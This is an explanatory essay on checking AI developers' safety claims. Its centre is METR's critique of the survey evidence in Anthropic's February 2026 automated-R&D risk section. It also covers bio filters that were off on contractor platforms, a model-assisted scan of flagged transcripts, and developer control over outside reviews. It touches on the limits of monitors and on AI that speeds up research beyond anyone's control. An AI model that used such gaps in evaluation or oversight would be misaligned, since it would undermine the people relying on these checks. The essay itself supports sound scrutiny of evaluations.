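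The e-mail firm could write: "We have withheld the text of 12 of the 60 templates because they name real clients. Our auditor has read them and considers them typical of the rest. Other readers cannot check how difficult the 120 tasks based on them were." Client confidentiality does not justify leaving out the number of tasks, the number of failures or the version. These details rarely help an attacker, and nobody can weigh the result without them.

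The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a harder case. Anthropic removed a whole incident from its August 2026 Risk Report. It had asked an instance of its model Mythos 5, which had access to internal documents and messages, to check the draft for omissions. The model's review rated the incident among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned, and argued that the company could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticism fair but still left the incident out. It did print the criticism, so readers at least know that something important is missing.

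### Checking someone else's statement

A reader who didn't run the test can still find most of the faults described so far. These checks go from what needs only the document to what needs outside knowledge:

1. Find the claim in its strongest wording, because that is the version people will repeat.
2. Find the evidence that the claim depends on, by deleting each source in turn.
3. Recount that evidence. Look for missing answers, changed answers and a change of unit.
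4. Ask whether the test could have produced a worrying result, and how worrying.
5. Compare what the test measured with what the claim says, and look for a missing step.
6. Look for evidence from elsewhere.
7. Find out what any outside reviewer saw, and who could have stopped the review.
8. Give one verdict on the conclusion and another on the evidence.

Following this order saves work. If the claim depends on one survey, there is little point in checking the error bars on a benchmark the claim doesn't rely on.

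Members of Congress recently made the third and fifth checks. Anthropic had told them that it found three security incidents after reviewing 141,006 runs, but that count doesn't show which runs it left out. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents.

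### METR's check of a "very low" risk

All eight checks apply to one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The section covers AI systems that automate research and development, which could upset the balance of power between countries or speed up AI progress beyond anyone's control. The report focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the section's argument in detail.

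In its summary, Anthropic rates the risk "very low" and describes the model as "far from" being able to automate this work fully. In the section itself, Anthropic says only that the model is "not at (or very close to)" that point, and considers this enough to treat the risk as "low". The argument has to support the summary's stronger wording.

The report lists five pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
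|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems from a public benchmark | Solved 21.24 on average |
| First internal set of research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal set of research tasks | 0.613, above the limit of 0.6 for ruling out the skills of an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold |
| Speed of improvement from model to model | Relatively steady, with low confidence |

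Without the survey, the case has almost no support. The model did so well on the two internal sets that they are no longer evidence that it lacks the skills. The table does not specify what score on the software problems would have been a warning, and Anthropic has little confidence in its measure of progress. METR likewise identifies the survey as the main evidence.

The survey asked whether Anthropic could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Only 11 of the 16 participants gave the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted the other five and wrote that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never answered the question directly.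 METR considers "fifteen of sixteen, after follow-up" the accurate count.

The answer options limited the survey more than the miscount did. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1 in 1,000. So even unanimous answers from a larger sample couldn't have shown that the risk was very low. METR suggests adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

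The arithmetic for clean tests does not help either. If the fifteen were a random sample of staff, the upper bound on the share who would have disagreed would be about 18%. This bounds how common an opinion is, but the danger depends on whether the opinion is right.

METR found several other reasons why the survey might understate the model's abilities. The survey's title referred to the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the table with the key question asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR read summaries of those exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure, but people may still feel less free to speak in a direct conversation than in a survey. METR's own trial with software developers had also made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

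The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the tools around the model, but the report left out "modest", which made the result look stronger. Staff who doubt that small improvements would be enough may think that large ones would be.

The argument also has two gaps. First, Anthropic treats AI research as an early warning for other fields, on the grounds that it understands AI research best. METR thinks this is probably right but wants an argument for it, since a model might become dangerous in biology or cyberwarfare first. Second, a model could greatly speed up AI progress without replacing every researcher, for example if it wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. The survey hints at this, since respondents typically estimated that the model doubled their productivity, though METR's doubts about such estimates apply here too.

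METR's ratings show which step of the argument is in doubt. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it was uncertain whether the first claim was enough to establish the second.

METR (2026) writes that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that anyone had automated a dangerous field of research with it. The lack of reports is also a null result, but a fairly good one, because many people were using the model and a company that had automated its laboratory would have had reasons to say so. It is weaker evidence about users who would keep such a success secret.

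That evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR's agreement therefore supports "the risk was very low", but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good grounds for saying so in February. A statement that the survey could have supported would read:

"Fifteen of 16 staff thought it less likely than not that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Four of them said so only after we contacted them, and the sixteenth did not answer directly. The lowest available answer was 'below 50%', so their answers do not show that the risk is very low."

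### Earlier criticism, and what later reports changed

Outsiders had complained about such gaps before, including in the 2025 forum post mentioned in the second section, which reviewed the reports on that spring's models. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but it had not ruled out that Opus 4 was dangerous, so Sonnet 4 could still be dangerous too.

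The post also criticised weak elicitation. When DeepMind rescored its only test of AI research to allow several attempts, the result rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

High scores on these tests don't prove that a model is dangerous, because a written test may be much easier than a real attack. The companies could have made that argument in a paragraph. The post asked the companies to publish their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds. It said this should be easy.

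Anthropic's February 2026 report partly did this. It put the evidence in one table and printed a threshold beside the score that had passed it. Anthropic also gave METR the survey questions and let it publish its objections. But the report did not state which result would have led Anthropic to rate the risk higher. The clearest threshold also appeared just as the model crossed it, so that threshold could no longer support the conclusion.

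The August report dealt more directly with the speed of research, which is closer to METR's point about acceleration. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic now considers its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic is less confident in that judgement than before because its clearest tests no longer register improvements, so readers can see that the evidence has become weaker.

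The same report corrected an earlier one. According to The Next Web, Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as "very low" in February, but now says it was low at that time. Its filters against weapons requests had not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges over eleven months. Anthropic admits that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

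No reader could have found that error by studying the February report, because it didn't mention the platforms. A list of the places Anthropic had checked might have helped, since an employee who worked with the contractors could have noticed that their platforms were missing. "Not shown" is the hardest of the eight parts to write, because writers can list only the gaps they know about.

Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the exchanges for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate attack exercises and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 transcripts and 30 from the attack exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. As in the sabotage study by Souly and colleagues, reading flagged transcripts could not show how many harmful ones the model had missed. Anthropic concluded that other problems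 of this kind, still unknown to it, had become more likely.

### The limits of outside review

A reviewer depends on what the developer provides. For the section on automated research, METR received a confidential supplement with the survey questions, an internal review and some monitoring results. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold this material from the public, and it lacked the expertise to judge whether AI research gives early warning of dangers in biology or cybersecurity. Access has varied between reviews. METR read both the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, and Anthropic again supplied an unredacted version for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

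Readers of the review also have to take METR's word for what the confidential evidence shows. METR writes that private details about how staff use the model, and about its typical mistakes, were meaningful evidence of lower risk. It tries to mark each conclusion that relies on such material, so readers can at least see which ones they are taking on trust.

In the METR review described in the first section, Anthropic could have removed sensitive passages or vetoed publication, but did neither, and METR was free to disclose any removals. But even an unused veto affects how much readers can learn from a series of published reviews. If half of all reviews are critical and developers block half of those, two-thirds of the published reviews will be favourable, even if every review is honest.

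METR's one protection against this was that Anthropic allowed it to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people could have asked questions if none had appeared. The published review was critical, which suggests that Anthropic did not use its veto to avoid embarrassment in this case. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove sensitive details but not block publication.

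Giving a developer the chance to correct errors before publication can also make those errors harder to see. METR removed its objection to Anthropic's survey count from an updated version of its review because Anthropic, having read the draft, was expected to correct the count. The updated version reports no issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence and explains the miscount only in a footnote and an appendix. METR published both versions and recommends the original.

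The review also came too late to inform the decision to release Opus 4.6, though it could improve the next report. METR began its official work on 6 March and published on 8 May, when the model had already been in public use for months.

Some of these conditions are improving. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to confidential information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who appoint some of the company's directors, can now demand an outside review of the Risk Reports. When the August report came out, The Next Web noted that the Trust had not requested a review.
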